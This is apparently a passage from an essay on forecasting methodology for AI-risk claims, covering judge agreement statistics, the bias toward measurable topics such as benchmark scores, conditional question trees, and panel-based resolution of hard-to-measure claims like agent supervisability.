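The judges agree more often on the third claim than on the first, but its kappa is lower because each judge says "contradicts" for only a tenth of the reports. Two judges who did that at random would agree 82 percent of the time.

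High agreement between judges doesn't show that a claim has much empirical content. Judges would agree perfectly that no report contradicts "Agents will become harder to supervise or they will not". Kappa is then undefined, because chance agreement is also perfect. So we should also give the share of reports that both judges count as contradicting the claim, though this share depends on which reports we wrote. Judges from one camp may also agree because they share unstated assumptions, so recruiting from both camps would be better.

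The same check can show whether an exact question still matches the original claim. The judges could classify each report once by the verbal claim and once by the exact version. Reports that contradict only the exact version show what it added to the verbal claim, and reports that contradict only the verbal claim show what the exact version left out.

### Measuring what is easy to measure

A serious objection to all these methods is that requiring exact questions favors topics that are easy to measure. There is some evidence for this. McCaslin and colleagues classified 48 percent of the topics in questions from forecasting sites as faster AI progress, 12 percent as alignment and 7 percent as harms. In the questions from their interviews, the shares were 36, 20 and 20 percent. Test scores and revenue are convenient to ask about because somebody already publishes them, but the institute's worried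 and skeptical participants found that many questions of this kind had little bearing on their dispute.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts that researchers can test small claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes AI systems deceptive, but argues that no model connects these findings to a probability of human extinction. During the COVID pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists fed hospital data into models whose predictions they could check against actual deaths.

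Conditional trees partly answer the objection, because their questions are chosen for their bearing on the large claim rather than for convenience. But they don't supply the missing model, since a tree records only what people believe about the connection between the questions and the claim. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking after 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. That would test how well forecasters predict their own opinions, but not whether those opinions are right.

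Judges can decide claims that are merely hard to measure. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that have no other source of an answer. For the claim about supervision, a panel could read full records of agents' work from 2026 and 2028, without knowing which year each came from, and say which agents were harder to supervise. This would be slower and more expensive than counting planted actions, but closer to the original claim, and the panelists' rate of agreement would show whether their verdict is reliable.
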